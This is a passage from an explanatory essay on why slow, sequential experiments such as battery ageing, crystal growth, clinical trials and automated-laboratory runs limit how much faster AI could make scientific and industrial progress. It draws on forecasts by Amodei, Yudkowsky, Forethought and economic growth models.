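Here k is the thermal conductivity of hot solid silicon (about 22 watts per metre per degree), G is the temperature gradient just above the melt, ρ is the density (2,300 kilograms per cubic metre) and L is the heat released on solidifying (1.8 megajoules per kilogram). With a gradient of 2,500 degrees per metre, v is 0.8 millimetres a minute, close to what manufacturers achieve. At that speed, a crystal two metres long takes nearly two days to grow. A steeper gradient would allow faster growth, but it would also strain the crystal and could spoil it.

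Tests of corrosion and battery ageing take a long time because they measure how long something lasts. Steel in the open air typically loses a few hundredths of a millimetre a year, so a coating that should protect it for 20 years may look perfect after one year.

Testing many samples at once answers only some of these questions. A thousand batteries tested for a month provide 83 battery-years of data, enough to detect a common fault that occurs at random at any age. But the test gives no direct evidence about wear that begins in the fifth year, because none of the batteries is more than a month old.

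### Rounds that must follow one another

Designers also need the result of one test to decide what to try next. If a design needs ten successive month-long rounds of testing, it takes ten months, however many laboratories there are. Extra laboratories can shorten this only if running more tests in each round reduces the number of rounds needed.

Suppose that each round tests random variations on the best design so far, and that their performance follows a bell curve centred on that design's performance. On average, the best of 100 variations is 2.5 standard deviations better than the design it came from, so ten rounds bring a gain of 25 standard deviations. The table shows how many rounds the same gain takes with other numbers of variations per round.

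| Variations tested per round | Average gain per round, standard deviations | Monthly rounds for the same total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6 |

Ten thousand times as many laboratories therefore shorten the work from ten months to six. Choosing the variations well, instead of at random, could shorten it much more.

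In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "serial causal depth" for events that have to happen one after another. He points out that nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as internal combustion engines, and that the chip maker Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to get new chips twice as fast. Intel's choice suggests that it expects most future gains to build on discoveries it is still making. Yudkowsky thinks an extra decade is worth far more to science than extra scientists, though he blames scientific bureaucracy for much of the difference.

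### How fast technologies have improved

Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, tracked the best energy devices of each period, mostly from the late nineteenth century onward. They found that energy technologies improved by 3 to 13 per cent a year, compared with 19 to 37 per cent for the information technologies they had studied in 2006.

| What improved | Period | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
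|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8% | 2 years |
| Information stored per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26.2% | 3 years |
| Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 18.9% | 4 years |
| Power sent, times distance | 1889–2005 | 13.2% | 6 years |
| Engine power per kilogram | 1881–2002 | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Energy stored per dollar | 1950–2005 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Energy stored per kilogram | 1884–2005 | 2.8% | 25 years |

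Engine power per kilogram is a form of p in the inequality λ ≤ p/e. If p for a whole industry improved at the same pace and e stayed the same, the bound on growth would double in 13 years.

But these rates depended on the money and demand engineers had, and some have since changed. In 2005 lead-acid batteries still stored more energy per dollar than any other kind, and Koh and Magee saw no consistent trend that would lead lithium-ion batteries to overtake them. The price of lithium-ion battery packs then fell, after inflation, from over 1,000 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about 115 in 2024, so the storage a dollar bought grew by at least 17 per cent a year, nearly as fast as bandwidth. Manufacturers had begun making these batteries in huge numbers for cars, though the laws of electrochemistry hadn't changed.

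Improvement rates also varied within energy technology. The energy capacitors store per kilogram rose by nearly 15 per cent a year, though capacitors still held only about a hundredth as much as the best batteries. Magee's group later studied 28 technologies and found improvement rates from roughly 3 to 65 per cent a year.

Koh and Magee suggest that information technology has improved so much faster than energy technology mainly because it is more modular, so engineers can more easily improve one part of a system without redesigning the rest. Every energy conversion loses some energy, while information can travel without loss, but they do not think this directly explains the gap, since rising efficiency should have given energy technology an extra source of progress.

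When a device handles only milliwatts, its designers can accept power losses at the connections between parts. In a power station, such losses would be expensive and the heat could damage neighbouring parts, so the parts have to suit one another. Ten teams can redesign ten independent parts in one month, but the same work takes ten months if each redesign depends on the one before. Koh and Magee say that differences in demand could also explain the gap. Shorter tests may also contribute, since a programmer can often test a change in seconds, whereas an endurance test on an engine can last for weeks.

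### What a faster mind could change

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If the thinking in each round takes a time a and the experiment a time b, making the thinking s times as fast speeds up the whole round by a factor of

(a + b)/(a/s + b)

If a round of research takes three weeks of thinking and a one-week experiment, thinking 100 times as fast makes the round 3.9 times as fast. Even faster thinking can't make it more than four times as fast, because the experiment still takes a week. To speed up research by more than that, a better mind would also have to need fewer rounds.

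Amodei guesses that such AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expects this because most progress in the field seems to come from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes.

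Amodei is very sceptical about getting a century of progress in one year. If a century of progress in biology contains a chain of ten discoveries that each need a year of experiments, it will take at least ten years. Doing it in one year would require finishing each set of experiments in about five weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, goes further than Amodei, saying that AI research could compress decades of development into years or months. Months are plausible for software but much less so for anything that must be tested for durability.

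Treatments that work very well need smaller trials. To distinguish a drug that cures 55 per cent of patients from one that cures 50, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group. It needs only about 20 in each group if the drug cures 90 per cent rather than 55. Smaller trials are quicker to organise, but they do not shorten the wait for a side effect that appears after ten years.

Yudkowsky argues that instruments do not limit most research today, because most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep. Where instruments are the limit, as with large telescopes, scientists schedule every minute. If AI made thinking fast, investment would shift to faster instruments, though he accepts that building them would take time. But some experiments continue overnight, such as growing cells in an incubator or ageing batteries, so the length of experiments may still limit research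 in laboratories that close.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book he later wrote with Nate Soares, lists ways to spend less time waiting for experiments. An AI could find the answer in old data, combine several tests in one, or replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. It could also skip the test by building a device that works whichever theory is right. The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early, with most of the work done in its last two years on better equipment. The example is weaker than it looks because thousands of machines can read different pieces of a genome at once, whereas adding ovens does not shorten a single ageing test.

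### Accelerated ageing and simulation

Engineers seldom wait ten years to check that a product lasts ten years. They usually make it age faster, often by heating it. If a single reaction causes the damage, the Arrhenius law gives the factor by which heating speeds it up:

F = exp((E_a/R)(1/T_use − 1/T_test))

For an activation energy E_a of 50 kilojoules per mole, heating a battery from 25 to 60 °C gives an F of 8.3, so about 14 months in an oven simulate ten years of use. If the reaction that limits the battery's life instead has an activation energy of 30 kilojoules per mole, F is only 3.6 and the same test simulates just over four years. Heat can also completely hide problems such as the buildup of lithium metal inside a battery, which is most likely when the battery charges in the cold.

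Other shortcuts have failed in similar ways. Manufacturers often test coatings in a constant salt spray. Outdoors, zinc dries between showers and forms a protective layer, but in the test it stays wet, which can make it seem much less durable than it is. In medicine, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors expected this to prevent sudden deaths. In a trial whose first results were reported in 1989, patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

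Simulation can replace experiments when researchers know the equations and a computer can solve them accurately enough. Amodei thinks even a very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Some of the best predictions also depend on earlier experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from shapes that laboratories had spent about 50 years measuring.

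AlphaFold also partly tests Yudkowsky's 2013 suggestion that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold has since solved much of that problem, but nobody has built a molecular assembler. Yudkowsky was discussing what a superintelligence could do with the predictions, so this does not refute him, but it does show that a great deal of work remains after protein structures are known.

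### Growth models without a limit on parallel research

Some economic models ignore the difference between successive and simultaneous research. In one that the economist Charles Jones developed, the level of technology A improves at a relative rate of

(dA/dt)/A = cR^a/A^b

where R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent a allows for researchers getting in each other's way, and b for ideas getting harder to find. If a is a half, a millionfold increase in R makes progress a thousand times as fast, and a large enough increase would fit a century of progress into an afternoon.

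Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, told the research organisation Epoch AI that this cannot be right. Adding engineers to an assembly line speeds up its improvement, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. He still finds the model useful, and thinks it could be wrong in either direction. Large teams are inefficient partly because people exchange ideas slowly. AI systems that worked as a single large mind might avoid this, so progress could be faster than the model predicts.

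In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the think tank FAI raises a different objection, to Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast. Research productivity in the United States has halved every 13 years, and Erdil and Besiroglu assume that adding AI researchers can always make up for this. FAI expects the return on extra researchers to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. The halving alone is not much of an obstacle, because the number of AI researchers could double many times in 13 years, so FAI's case depends on whether extra researchers would continue to be useful.

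A fixed delay has a large effect on forecasts of how fast technology improves. Yudkowsky describes a naive calculation in which computing speed doubles every 18 months until the researchers themselves run on the computers and speed up with them. After a first doubling in 18 months, the second takes nine months and the third four and a half, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He does not believe these numbers, but thinks faster researchers would speed up progress considerably.

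Suppose that three of the original 18 months are time that silicon wafers spend in the factory, which faster thinking cannot shorten. The doublings then take 18, 10.5, 6.75 months and so on, but never less than three months. That limits λ to 2.8 per year, which is still six times its original value.

### Automated laboratories

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and measure the products, and AI proposes the next experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (July 2026) reports that the lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a powder needs three hours in the oven, automation doesn't shorten that time. Running 168 hours a week instead of 40 gives a factor of about four, so most of the rest presumably comes from faster handling and processing many samples at once.

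| Laboratory | Amount of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | About 100 times human speed | Dozens of reported new materials, in a paper later corrected |
| Recursion, a drug company | Up to 2.2 million experiments a week | Several drug candidates in clinical trials |
| Ginkgo Bioworks with OpenAI | More than 36,000 reactions | Protein production cost 40 per cent below a published benchmark |
| LUMI-lab | More than 1,700 lipids | 20.3 per cent gene editing in mouse lung cells |

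The 2023 A-Lab paper in *Nature* needed correcting after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. Some argued that many were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the simulations had assumed. The Ginkgo result comes from a preprint. The LUMI-lab result, which *LUMI lab* (2026) summarises from a paper in *Cell*, is for fatty molecules that carry genetic instructions into cells. It has the advantage of having been tested in live animals, though not yet in people.

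In the Ginkgo project, which lasted two months, OpenAI's model GPT-5 took about an hour per round to analyse the data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Even 20 rounds of this would have taken only 20 of the project's more than 1,400 hours. A model a thousand times as fast would have saved less than a day, unless it also proposed better experiments.

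Gains over a whole project are much smaller than gains in throughput. The drug company Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 per cent faster than usual. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that narrow scope, poorly integrated equipment and reliance on human-written rules have held back the first automated laboratories. Engineers can fix these problems. Hur (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, aims to reduce the number of experimental rounds and the cost of each experiment. A project that won US government funding in April 2026, described in NLR's *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery*, aims to develop catalysts ten times faster.

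### Testing during very fast growth

An industrial explosion could provide more laboratories. Forethought expects progress in some technologies to speed up only after the explosion has begun, because they need physical infrastructure for experiments. This is most likely in fields that need very large equipment, such as particle physics. More laboratories would help much less where many rounds of experiments must be done one after another.

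Fast growth also makes some long tests unnecessary. Binder's solar power system would double almost as fast with film that lasted only a month, so a month of outdoor testing would be enough to start building. Waiting a year would make little sense, because a system that doubled every 16 days could grow from supplying the world's present energy use to covering all the land in about four and a half months.

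The main danger of such fast growth is a fault that appears late. At one doubling every 16 days, more than 90 per cent of the film would be less than two months old when growth stopped. If film failed at the age of six months, nearly all of it would fail within the same two months. Harm to health or the environment can take much longer to discover. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, but chemists only realised in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. By comparison, an economy whose energy use doubled every year from today's level would reach the limits set by sunlight and waste heat on Earth within about 13 years.
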